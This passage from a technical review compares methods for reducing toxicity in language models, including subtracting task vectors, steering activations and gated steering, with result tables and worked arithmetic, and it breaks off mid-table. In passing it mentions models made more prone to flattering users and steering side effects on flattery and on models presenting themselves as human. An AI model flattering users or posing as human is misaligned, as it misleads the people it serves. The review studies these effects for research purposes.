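On 100 test instructions that invited toxic replies, the number of toxic replies fell from 20 to 6, a drop of about three standard errors. On 100 ordinary instructions, neither the original nor the edited model gave any. GPT-4 scored the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 6.85 to 7.13 on the toxic instructions but fell from 7.87 to 7.63 on the ordinary ones. The researchers also compared the replies themselves. They preferred the edited model on 36 toxic instructions and the original on 24, with 40 ties, while on ordinary instructions they preferred the edited model on 27 and the original on 31. Both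 differences could be due to chance, so the test supports lower toxicity without an obvious loss of helpfulness, though it could have missed a small one. The researchers were surprised that the edited model sometimes refused when asked to insult someone, although nothing in the instruction data had taught it to refuse.

### Keeping what other task vectors share

LoRA limits how much a task vector can contain, but it doesn't separate toxicity from the vector's other contents. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) try to separate them by comparing the toxic vector with task vectors from unrelated fine-tuning. Whatever the toxic vector shares with the task vector of a model trained on physics problems is probably not toxicity, so they subtract only the rest.

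They do this separately for each weight matrix. First they apply a singular value decomposition to each task vector's change in that matrix,

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are the directions in which the change can move the matrix's output, and P = UUᵀ is the projection that keeps those directions and deletes all others. They then multiply the projections of two task vectors. Suppose that the first vector can write along the x and y axes and the second along x and z:

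P₁P₂ = diag(1, 1, 0) · diag(1, 0, 1) = diag(1, 0, 0)

Only the x axis survives both projections, with an eigenvalue of 1, so it is the shared direction. In real models directions rarely match exactly. The eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between the closest directions of the two vectors, and Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if the eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle below about 23 degrees. Projecting the toxic vector onto the shared directions gives its shared component, and subtracting that from the toxic vector gives the unique component:

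W_unique = W − P_shared W

They repeat this with each vector in the pool, which shrinks the unique component at every step, and then subtract a multiple of what remains from the model.

Damirchi and colleagues made two toxic vectors for Llama 2 7B, one from ToxiGen and one from RealToxicityPrompts, using a variant of LoRA with rank 256. For comparison, they downloaded versions of the same model that other people had fine-tuned. They count seven of these in the main text but list ten in the appendix, including models for clinical notes, physics problems, questions about the Roman Empire and text in 500 languages, as well as several chat models.

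| Llama 2 7B | Unedited | Plain negation | Unique part, ToxiGen vector | Unique part, RealToxicityPrompts vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on ToxiGen | 79.1 | 73.1 | 32.1 | |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 51.4 | 17.3 | | 5.9 |
| GSM8K (math) | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 14.5 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 39.0 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 39.7 |
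| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 48.1 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 48.1 |
| Average of the four control tasks | 35.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 34.7 |

The paper reports a 47 percent reduction in toxicity on ToxiGen, but the drop from 79.1 to 32.1 is 47 percentage points, or 59 percent in relative terms. The loss of ability is also easy to underestimate. The fall from 41.7 to 39.5 on MMLU removes about an eighth of the model's margin over random guessing.

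The unique component removed much more toxicity than plain negation did, and it lowered average ability less than half as much. Part of that gap may exist because the plain and decomposed vectors came from different toxic models. Damirchi and colleagues took their comparison figures from Wang and colleagues, who did their own fine-tuning. Each vector also had an advantage on its own test, because it came from the training half of the same dataset. The table does not show whether the ToxiGen vector would reduce toxicity in other kinds of text.

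Varying the pool while keeping the toxic vector the same gives the better evidence that decomposition causes the improvement. In every version, toxicity fell as the negation coefficient rose, and beyond some point performance on the control tasks fell too. With the full pool, control-task performance fell most slowly and the balance between toxicity and ability was best. Control-task performance fell most with a pool of only two chat models. The mixed-content explanation predicts this pattern, since a larger pool helps identify more of the abilities to protect.

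The threshold of 0.85 is a compromise. At higher values, the method misclassifies shared directions as unique, and control accuracy falls sharply under strong negation. At 0.8, it protects too many directions, and toxicity stays relatively high even with coefficients (λ) of about 4.5 to 5. The original experiments used a λ of 1 or less. The unique component apparently needs a larger coefficient because so little of the toxic vector is left.

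The method could be fragile for two reasons. Projections ignore sign, so a direction counts as shared even if the two models moved opposite ways along it. The pool also includes Meta's own chat model, which was trained to avoid abuse. If that training moved the model along the same directions as the toxic fine-tuning, the method would classify part of the toxicity as shared and protect it.

The second problem is that full fine-tuning usually changes a weight matrix in every direction to some degree. The change then has full rank, so UUᵀ is the identity matrix and deletes nothing. With a pool of such vectors, the whole toxic vector would count as shared. An implementation therefore has to discard the weak directions first, but the paper gives no rule for this step, only a threshold for the eigenvalues later on.

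### Comparing with a single good module

Hu and colleagues used a similar idea two years earlier, with one comparison vector instead of a pool. They trained two LoRA modules for LLaMA-7B, an "expert" on ordinary instructions and an "anti-expert" on toxic or false replies. The toxic replies came from Zhang and colleagues' dataset. Their method, Extraction-before-Subtraction, treats each row of the two weight changes as a pair of vectors, v⁺ from the expert and v⁻ from the anti-expert. It scales both to length 1 and adds them to get the direction halfway between them. It then treats the part of v⁻ along this direction as general ability and subtracts only the remainder from v⁺.

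For example, let v⁺ = (1, 0) and v⁻ = (0.6, 0.8). The halfway direction is (1.6, 0.8), the part of v⁻ along it is (0.8, 0.4), and the remainder is (−0.2, 0.4). With λ = 1, the two methods give

- direct subtraction: (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)
- Extraction-before-Subtraction: (1, 0) − (−0.2, 0.4) = (1.2, −0.4)

In this example, direct subtraction removes 60 percent of what the expert had learned in its own direction, while the new method increases it by 20 percent. The new method never weakens the expert's own contribution, because the remainder it subtracts never points toward v⁺. However, it treats part of v⁻ as "general ability" even when there is none. If v⁺ and v⁻ are at right angles and have nothing in common, the halfway direction still captures half of v⁻'s squared length.

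On 200 test instructions, the expert trained on the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset gave toxic replies 12.5 percent of the time. Direct subtraction at its best strength, λ = 0.4, reduced this to 10 percent, and Extraction-before-Subtraction at λ = 2 reduced it to 6 percent. The difference between the two methods is eight replies, about 1.5 standard errors, so it is suggestive at most. For an expert trained on another dataset, WizardLM, direct subtraction raised the rate from 14.5 percent to 16 percent, while Extraction-before-Subtraction lowered it to 10.5 percent.

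The two methods differ more clearly in collateral damage. In the truthfulness experiments, direct subtraction produced repetitive text once λ passed 0.6. When Hu and colleagues asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the model at λ = 0.6 chose the tortoise and then repeated variations of one sentence about moving slowly and steadily. At λ = 1, its answer was completely corrupted. With Extraction-before-Subtraction, the model stayed fluent throughout the range and grew more truthful as λ rose. At moderate settings (λ = 0.2 for direct subtraction and λ = 1 for Extraction-before-Subtraction), both models did about as well as the unedited expert on tests of knowledge, math and instruction-following.

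### Repairs tested on image models

The remaining repairs have most of their evidence from image models, so their benefit for toxicity in language models is less certain.

*NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024) addresses the variation between fine-tuning runs. Changing settings such as the learning rate moved CLIP's accuracy on the task to forget by as much as 15 points after negation. Developers normally train many candidates and keep the best, but Kim and colleagues use them all. They compare 10 to 30 task vectors entry by entry, set an entry to zero unless every vector gives it the same sign, and subtract the average of the remaining entries. With 30 vectors, only 5 to 10 percent of the weights change. If signs were random and independent, about two entries in a billion would survive, so the agreement reflects something the runs have in common.

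In CLIP's ViT-B/32, this lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks to 20.8 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for the best single vector, at almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The discarded entries, whose signs conflicted, also contained some information about the tasks. When Kim and colleagues subtracted only those entries, accuracy at recognizing car models fell from 59.6 to 40.2 percent. It fell to 27.4 percent when they subtracted only the entries whose signs agreed.

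Agreement between runs is also a poor way to separate unwanted behavior from whatever else a model learns from the same data. Thirty models trained on the same abusive comments would all learn abuse, but they would also all learn the comments' other consistent features, such as their format. A comparison in *Unmerge* is consistent with this. An image classifier had to forget five of its 100 classes. Its accuracy on new images of the remaining classes was 72.8 percent after plain negation and 73.5 percent after NegMerge, compared with 80.5 percent for a model retrained without the five classes. *Unmerge* attributes the shortfall to overlap between the subtracted vector and directions that the remaining classes use.

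The method in *Unmerge*, which extracts the part to forget from an earlier fine-tuning change, reached 79.3 percent. Damirchi and colleagues classify each direction as either shared or unique, but this method reduces the subtraction gradually. If σ is the cosine of the angle between a direction to forget and the nearest direction to keep, the method multiplies the subtraction in that direction by roughly

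1 / (1 + ρσ²)

where ρ sets how strongly it protects the kept classes. A direction with no overlap gets the full subtraction, and with ρ = 3 a completely shared one gets a quarter of it. Removing this protection cost essentially all of the improvement over simply deleting the forget directions. The comparison with NegMerge is somewhat uneven, because *Unmerge* uses examples of what to keep and NegMerge uses only examples of what to forget. There is also a small language result. On TOFU, a test of forgetting facts about fictional authors, Llama-3.2-3B kept a general usefulness score of 0.630, compared with 0.650 for a model that had never seen the facts.

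Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues deal with the other cause of damage, the move into untested territory. They replace the network with its tangent approximation at the pretrained weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ − λτ) = f(x; θ₀) − λ τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

In this model, subtracting a vector has exactly the opposite effect of adding it, however large λ is. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in this form and negated the resulting vectors. In ViT-B/32, average accuracy on the target tasks fell to 10.9 percent, compared with 24.0 percent after ordinary negation, while ImageNet accuracy was about the same (60.8 and 60.7 percent). In the larger ViT-L/14, target accuracy fell to 7.9 percent instead of 18.0, and ImageNet accuracy was 72.5 percent with both methods.

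Applying the ordinary task vectors to the tangent model, without new fine-tuning, brought ViT-B/32 down to 14.8 percent. About 70 percent of the improvement was therefore achieved with the same vectors, so in CLIP much of the trouble with negation seems to come from the network's curvature and less from what the vectors contain. However, the edited model has to run as an approximation, which needs the extra gradient term for every input.

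Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary network and change the fine-tuning. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change toward right angles with one another, which they prove reduces interference between tasks. They report consistent gains from combining it with several existing task arithmetic methods. They also observe that the columns of CLIP's pretrained weight matrices are nearly at right angles, and take this as a sign that pretraining separates features. This evidence is weak, because random vectors with 768 entries, the width of that model, would also be within a few degrees of right angles.

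Some theory supports subtracting a reduced vector. Li and colleagues prove that their guarantees for negation still hold, with minimal loss, when the task vector is replaced by a low-rank approximation or its small rows are set to zero. This fits the finding that LoRA modules and sparse vectors can still make a model forget. For contradictory tasks, the same analysis gives a limit on λ that shrinks as 1/α², where α is the correlation between the two tasks, so doubling the correlation cuts the largest safe subtraction to about a quarter. Because they analyze a very simplified model, these results do not give a value of λ for a real language model.

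## Subtracting a steering vector to reduce toxicity

Most methods for fixing a toxic task vector remove what it shares with harmless material. A steering vector is computed by comparing toxic texts with harmless ones, which already cancels some of what they share. How much cancels depends on which texts the developer chooses. If the toxic texts are forum posts and the harmless ones are encyclopedia articles, the vector will also contain the other differences between those two kinds of writing.

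### Making the vector

In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built matched pairs of texts to avoid this problem. They had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts without a prompt, kept the 500 that Perspective API scored as most toxic, and asked GPT-4 to rephrase each one respectfully without changing its meaning. They then discarded pairs whose texts differed a lot in likelihood, because those texts might differ more in fluency than in toxicity.

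Each text yields one activation vector per token. The developer reduces these to a single vector per text, either by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's vector, which the model computes from the whole text. The steering vector v is the average of the per-text vectors for the toxic texts minus the average for the harmless ones.

Developers usually find the layer by trial. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* recommends the middle layers, though its vector for making GPT-2 XL write about weddings had its largest effect at layer 6 of 48. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) search more systematically. They try layers between a quarter and four fifths of the way through the model, combine each with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3, and keep the combination that scores best on validation data. They also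 reject any combination that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, with a limit of 0.1 on the average KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

Four of the five methods in the benchmark edit every token, while the fifth edits only those after the user's instruction.

### Subtraction and projection

Subtracting αv moves every activation by the same amount. The main alternative is projection, which removes however much of the direction an activation contains. If r is v scaled to length 1, projection gives

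h_new = h − (r · h) r

It has no coefficient to tune. A variant called affine concept editing removes the same component and then puts back the amount that is typical of harmless text:

h_new = h − (r · h) r + m r, where m is the average of r · h over harmless texts

Suppose that r · h averages 5 on toxic texts and 2 on harmless ones, so that v = 3r. The three edits then have these effects on the average text of each kind:

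| Component along r | Before | Subtraction, α = 1 | Projection | Affine editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless text | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Subtraction shifts the toxic text's average activation along the steering vector to the harmless average, but it also pushes the harmless text below that average by the same amount. Projection sets the activations of both along that direction to zero, which may be an unusual value for either kind of text. Affine editing leaves the harmless average unchanged, but it still erases the variation among individual texts along that direction.

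### Activation addition

In 2024, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* claimed that activation addition, using the prompts "Love" and "Hate", achieved state-of-the-art detoxification. On RealToxicityPrompts, it lowered the average Perspective toxicity score of Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. For Llama 3 8B, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, and disfluency barely changed.

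A later version of the paper withdrew the claim after tests against newer methods. Steering reduced toxicity in Llama 3 8B by 20 percent on RealToxicityPrompts, from 0.127 to 0.101, and by 6 percent on posts from /pol/, a message board on 4chan. It also raised disfluency from 16.0 to 20.4 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 19.3 to 48.0 on the /pol/ posts. The best competing method, which combines the output probabilities of several models and a classifier, reduced toxicity by 29 and 37 percent on the two tests with almost no loss of fluency.

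The words "Love" and "Hate" alone are a weak basis for a toxicity vector. They differ in sentiment at least as much as in toxicity, and a text can be angry without being abusive, or abusive in a cheerful tone. Because the vector isn't averaged over many word pairs, it also includes every accidental difference between these two words.

Li, Jiang and colleagues got much larger reductions from their matched pairs. They steered each attention head (one of the parallel units a layer uses to draw information from earlier tokens) separately. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 57 to 6 percent in GPT-2 Large and from 55 to 17 percent in Llama 2 7B. The output also became less fluent, and its perplexity rose from 27.3 to 37.8 in GPT-2 Large and from 17.7 to 29.2 in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 13B, steering reduced the share from 56 to 19 percent, compared with 44 percent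 for LoRA fine-tuning on non-toxic text, at about the same perplexity. Steering made GPT-2 Large 14 percent slower, which is more than the added arithmetic alone would suggest but small compared with the slowdown from methods that run additional models.

### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

A developer can take the direction from a sparse autoencoder instead of a difference of averages. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a type of word.

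Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, fed profane and derogatory words through existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They picked out the directions that responded to the most tokens, and checked by hand that these were about toxic language. Then they subtracted one direction d from the residual stream at every token:

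h_new = h − s · a_max · d

Here a_max is the largest amount of that direction found in the autoencoder's training data, and s is a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. At s = 1, the edit subtracts an amount of the direction equal to a_max.

Goyal and colleagues scored continuations of the 1,199 challenge prompts with Detoxify and had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 250 of them. In GPT-2 Small, the best direction brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but nearly all of the model's output was incoherent from a strength of 1.5. These toxicity scores are therefore little evidence of whether the edit would be useful. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before in nearly all settings, and its toxicity score fell to 0.11 at the highest strength. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's size or the design of its autoencoder could explain the difference, but their experiment could not separate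 the two.

At the highest strength, accuracy on seven standard benchmarks barely changed in either model. The largest drop on any one benchmark was about 6 percent in GPT-2 and 2 percent in Gemma. Goyal and colleagues infer that GPT-2 kept its knowledge and only had trouble choosing replacement words. That may be right, but GPT-2 Small performs close to chance on several of these benchmarks, so it had little measurable ability to lose. The benchmarks also score the probabilities of ready-made answers, which a model can rank correctly even if the text it writes is incoherent, so that text has to be tested separately.

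Steering also preserved the model's knowledge about abusive language. A steered, instruction-tuned version of Gemma answered questions about the history of a swear word and the harm done by slurs much as it had before steering, except that it censored or altered some of the offensive words.

A larger dictionary made detoxification less effective. Gemma's toxicity scores were 0.062 higher on average with 65,000 directions than with 16,000. This happened because the broad toxic directions had split into several narrow ones, so subtracting one left the others in place. Subtracting the sum of the toxic directions reduced the gap to 0.01.

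### Correcting the vector from layer to layer

After an edit at one layer, later layers keep computing from the rest of the text and can bring some of the toxicity back. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat this as a problem of control engineering, like keeping a room at a set temperature while heat leaks out. They steer at every layer. Let r(k) be the average harmless activation at layer k minus the average toxic one, measured after the corrections at earlier layers. The correction they add at layer k is

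u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i · Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

The first term corrects for the gap that remains at this layer, but on its own it never quite closes the gap if later layers keep reopening it. The second term adds up the gaps at earlier layers, so the correction grows when the error persists. This can overshoot, so the third term weakens the correction when the gap is already shrinking. If the gaps at three successive layers are 4, 2 and 1, with K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05, the third correction is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55, compared with 1 from the first term alone.

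The developer computes all of this controller's corrections in advance from training texts, and the model applies the same ones to every input. Despite its name, the controller does not monitor what the model is writing.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with ten runs per setting. A classifier scored the outputs, and Llama3-8B-Instruct judged them separately.

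| | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (Llama judge) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma2-2B**, unedited | 4.17% | 13.4% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Activation addition | 3.96% | 13.4% | 14.69 | 53.0% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20% | 5.4% | 14.60 | 51.7% |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68% | 3.2% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| Feedback controller | 0.51% | 2.9% | 15.22 | 51.3% |
| **Llama3-8B**, unedited | 5.80% | 15.0% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
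| Activation addition | 5.57% | 15.7% | 9.71 | 65.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.82% | 6.7% | 9.40 | 64.3% |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 1.21% | 5.1% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
| Feedback controller | 0.72% | 4.4% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Contrastive activation addition uses a difference of averages over many texts. The version of Mean-AcT shown does too, but it recomputes the difference at each layer after steering the earlier layers. This is equivalent to using the controller with only its first term.

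The controller cut toxicity about eightfold in both models, as measured by the classifier. Measured by the language-model judge, the reduction was 4.6-fold in Gemma and 3.4-fold in Llama according to Nguyen and colleagues' table, although their text says the eightfold reduction holds there too. Simpler methods achieved much of the same reduction. Contrastive activation addition cut the classifier's count to less than a third, but activation addition, which uses two prompts, barely reduced it. The controller's advantage over Mean-AcT on Gemma, 0.17 percentage points, is smaller than the reported variation of 0.21 points for each method.

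The controller raised perplexity by 9 percent in Gemma and 6 percent in Llama. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points in Gemma, about 6 percent of the model's margin over guessing, and by 0.8 points in Llama. Contrastive activation addition lowered MMLU accuracy by almost as much and removed less toxicity.

### Giving some examples more weight

An ordinary average weights all toxic comments equally, including mild ones and ones mostly about something else. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) give more weight to comments that express toxicity most clearly. They estimate how much training on each comment would increase the model's preference for toxic over harmless completions, counting changes less if they would disturb the model's other predictions. They compute these estimates separately for each layer, because a comment can matter at one layer and hardly at all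 at another.

They used the scores to modify two existing methods, Act and LinEAS. Both replace each number a in an activation with ωa + β, so subtracting a fixed vector is the special case ω = 1. Act fits these maps one layer after another, while LinEAS fits all layers together. They fitted the maps to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless online comments and used a language model to judge the outputs.

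| | Toxic, main test | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | WikiText perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B**, unedited | 34.4% | 10.7% | 32.3 | 55.0% |
| Act | 8.3% | 1.6% | 32.4 | 52.4% |
| Act, weighted | 3.1% | 1.6% | 51.6 | 43.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 4.1% | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 3.4% | 34.6 | 52.0% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B**, unedited | 26.8% | 12.3% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
| Act | 25.7% | 7.1% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
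| Act, weighted | 17.7% | 6.4% | 34.7 | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 10.1% | 4.7% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 5.2% | 3.9% | 25.1 | 55.4% |

Weighted LinEAS gave the best results overall. On the main test, it left a fifth as much toxicity as plain LinEAS in Gemma and half as much in Llama, without lowering MMLU scores further. On RealToxicityPrompts, it improved on plain LinEAS by less than one percentage point in each model, which is within sampling error for at most 1,000 prompts. Plain Act did better than weighted LinEAS on that test in Gemma.

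Weighted Act halved Llama's MMLU score, to near the 25 percent expected from guessing. Llama's perplexity rose by less than half, so measuring only fluency would have understated the damage. GPT-2 Small showed the opposite pattern, with incoherent output but steady benchmark scores.

### Steering only when it is needed

All of these edits apply to every input, including the harmless ones, which are most of what an ordinary user writes. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this can affect a harmless prompt. They steered a model away from bananas, their stand-in for toxic content. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the unsteered model began a story about an old man in a forest and his two sons. After ordinary steering with a difference of averages, it wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class in a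 computer program.

Their remedy is a gate, a small classifier at each steered layer that estimates how toxic the current token's activation looks:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b)))

h_new = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

T can be any steering method. The gate's output sets what fraction of the way the activation moves toward its steered value, so an output of 0.05 moves it a twentieth of the way. The researchers fit θ and b on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, after which the gate adds very little computation. With the gate, the model again began a story about an old man, even at twice the steering strength.

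In the toxicity comparison, each method could raise Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5 percent and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3 percent. The reported result for each method is the lowest toxicity it reached within these limits on damage to the model. The prompts came from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a set written to draw toxic replies from language models.

| Toxicity, % | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
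|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same, gated | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| The same, gated | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The gate helped in every case because it spared harmless text, which allowed stronger steering within the same limit. CAST, an earlier conditional method, either steers an input or does not. It did well on the larger Qwen model but removed little toxicity from Gemma.

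Goyal and colleagues also tried two conditional versions of their edit. One steered a whole text if any token in it activated a toxic direction, and the other steered only the tokens that did. In GPT-2 Small, both largely preserved fluency at strengths where constant steering had ruined it, but they removed less toxicity. The per-token version left toxicity scores 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the per-text version. In Gemma, both were nearly as effective as constant steering.

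A gate can only act on toxicity it detects. If it mainly recognizes insults and swearing, hateful text in polite language might pass through unsteered, and neither study tested this with ToxiGen. When a harmless prompt leads into abuse, the gate may also open too late, after the model has written the first offensive word.

### Effects that vary between prompts

An edit that lowers average toxicity can still fail on particular prompts. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering as effective on average but inconsistent across inputs, with the opposite of the intended effect on some. Some behaviors hardly respond to steering at all.

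Braun looked for the cause in the training data, using contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each pair of training examples gives its own difference vector, and the steering vector is their average. The average alone does not show how well the differences agree. For example, take two behaviors with two training pairs each:

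- the first has differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1)
- the second has differences (1, 3) and (1, −3)

Both cases have the steering vector (1, 0). In the first, each difference has a cosine of 0.995 with this vector, so the differences all point in nearly the same direction. In the second, the cosine is 0.32, and the steering vector describes neither example well. Braun found that higher cosines predicted more reliable steering. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers overlapped less along the steering direction.

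Changing the wording of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple a description of a behavior. The experiments did not include toxic writing, but a single direction seems likely to be too simple for toxicity as well, since threats, slurs and sexual insults need not share one.

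One response is to weight the steering better. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on each attention head to tell toxic from harmless text, then multiplied the steering strength at that head by the classifier's accuracy. This favors heads where the two kinds of text are easy to separate, but only mildly, because a head whose classifier guesses at random still gets half the full strength, for an accuracy of 0.5. The influence scores of Dixon and colleagues serve a similar purpose for training examples. Neither method guarantees that toxicity falls on every prompt, and the averages in the tables above would hide a minority of prompts on which it rose. Researchers could check for this by reporting the share of prompts whose toxicity score increased.

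### Changes in other traits

A vector made to change one trait can change others, including ones that fluency and exam scores do not measure. Siu and colleagues built their benchmark, first released as SteeringControl, to measure this. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods and tested each steered model on the traits that the vector was not meant to affect. If y_d is the score on test d, their measure of these side effects over n tests is

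entanglement = √( (1/n) · Σ (y_d, steered − y_d, original)² )

Entanglement counts improvements in test scores as well as losses, because the developer intended neither. For instance, if the score on one test rises by 6 percentage points and the score on another falls by 8, the entanglement is about 7 points.

Vectors meant to reduce false statements also shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25 percent to the right in one case and up to 28 percent to the left in another. Across the benchmark, steering most easily disturbed social behaviors, such as flattering users and presenting themselves as human, with losses of up to 76 percent. In the SteeringControl version, scores for reasoning and factual accuracy usually changed little. Relying on MMLU, the usual check that steering did no harm, would therefore have missed many of these effects.

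The benchmark did not include a vector against toxic writing. The closest trait it measured was explicit bias, based on whether a model agreed with toxic ToxiGen statements about demographic groups. The toxicity experiments above reported no tests of flattery or political views, so any side effects on such traits are unknown.

In the SteeringControl results for Llama and Qwen, conditional steering also lowered entanglement, often considerably, with only a slight loss of effectiveness. It produced most of the best trade-offs between the two. Removing the limit on KL divergence made steering slightly stronger but increased side effects.

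The same subtraction works on broader character traits. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors to do this. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, automatically extracts activations associated with it, and computes the vector as a difference of average activations. Adding the vector with a negative coefficient suppresses the trait, for example after fine-tuning has made a model more likely to flatter users. Chen and colleagues reported that subtracting these vectors also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability.

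### The sign test

A low toxicity score may mean that the edit removed toxicity or that it disrupted the model's writing in general. Applying the same vector with the opposite sign can help distinguish the two. If the vector represents toxicity, subtracting it should lower the score and adding it should raise it. If both lower the score, the vector is mostly disrupting the model's writing.

Let s(0) be the score of the unedited model, s(+) the score after adding αv, and s(−) the score after subtracting it. The effect can be split into two parts:

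directional part = ( s(+) − s(−) ) / 2

common part = ( s(+) + s(−) ) / 2 − s(0)

Suppose 20 percent of a model's outputs are toxic without steering, 5 percent after subtracting the vector and 8 percent after adding it. Toxicity falls by 15 percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second, so the common part of the effect is a reduction of 13.5 points and the directional part is only 1.5. Someone who tried only subtraction would have reported a fourfold reduction in toxicity without learning that addition produces most of the same reduction.

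*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri et al., 2026) reports this pattern in ProGen2, a model that writes sequences of amino acids instead of words. A generated protein counts as toxic if a classifier predicts that it is a toxin, like those in venom. The researchers took the difference between average activations on toxic and non-toxic proteins and either added it or projected it out at all layers. Both edits sharply reduced the share of proteins classified as toxic, but they also made the proteins less like natural ones and less likely to fold into a stable shape. When the researchers edited one layer at a time, only edits to the last layers had the expected effects, with addition increasing toxicity and projection reducing it.

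A simple classifier could detect toxicity from ProGen2's activations in the middle and later layers, so missing information did not cause the steering failure. Steering along a direction can work poorly even when that direction distinguishes two kinds of text or protein.

The result shows why a toxicity score needs a check of this sort. Proteins are a very different kind of data, so it does not establish that steering against abusive language fails in the same way. The original GPT-2 Large experiment with task vectors passes the check, since adding the vector made toxic outputs far more common and subtracting it made them rarer. For steering, the check requires little more than a second run with the sign of α reversed. A vector can pass and still do damage, so the check does not replace measures of fluency and ability.

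## How a weight change and an activation shift are related

In 2023, soon after Alex Turner and colleagues presented activation addition, people in an online discussion asked how it differed from the negated task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues, which had already reduced toxicity. Turner said the two weren't obviously comparable, since one subtracts weights and the other subtracts activations, and guessed that they were not very similar. Another participant saw them as variations on one idea and argued that whatever works on weights usually works on activations too. Both were partly right, because in a single linear layer a weight change has the same effect as a steering vector plus a correction that depends on the input. How much the methods differ depends on how much that correction matters.

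### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, called the bias. Let ΔW be the part of the task vector that belongs to this matrix. The two edits then give these outputs:

- negation: (W − λΔW)h + b = (Wh + b) − λΔWh
- steering: Wh + b − αv = Wh + (b − αv)

Negation shifts the output by −λΔWh, which varies with the input. Steering shifts it by −αv whatever the input is, which is the same as changing the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, combine the two in one formula:

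h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

LoRA changes only the weight term and steering changes only the bias term, while fine-tuning a whole layer can change both. Subtraction corresponds to negative values of the multipliers m₁ and m₂.

To find out how much of a weight change steering can reproduce, let μ be the average input and split the shift into two parts:

ΔWh = ΔWμ + ΔW(h − μ)

The part ΔWμ is the same for every input, so it is a steering vector. The remainder ΔW(h − μ) averages to zero over all inputs, and steering leaves it out. No other constant vector c comes closer to the weight change, because

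average of |ΔWh − c|² = average of |ΔW(h − μ)|² + |ΔWμ − c|²

and only the last term depends on c. It is zero when c = ΔWμ.

The vector ΔWμ comes from comparing two models on the same texts. Developers usually make a steering vector by comparing one model's average activations on two kinds of text. So although every weight change in a linear layer contains a steering vector, that vector may point in a different direction from the usual one.

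### A toxic input and a neutral one

Suppose that the first component of an activation stands for abuse and the second for ordinary English, and that the weight change responds only to abuse:

ΔW = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]]

Let the toxic input be (2, 1) and the neutral input (0, 1). If both are equally common, the average input μ is (1, 1) and the steering vector ΔWμ is (0.5, 0).

| Edit | Shift for the toxic input | Shift for the neutral input |
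|---|---|---|
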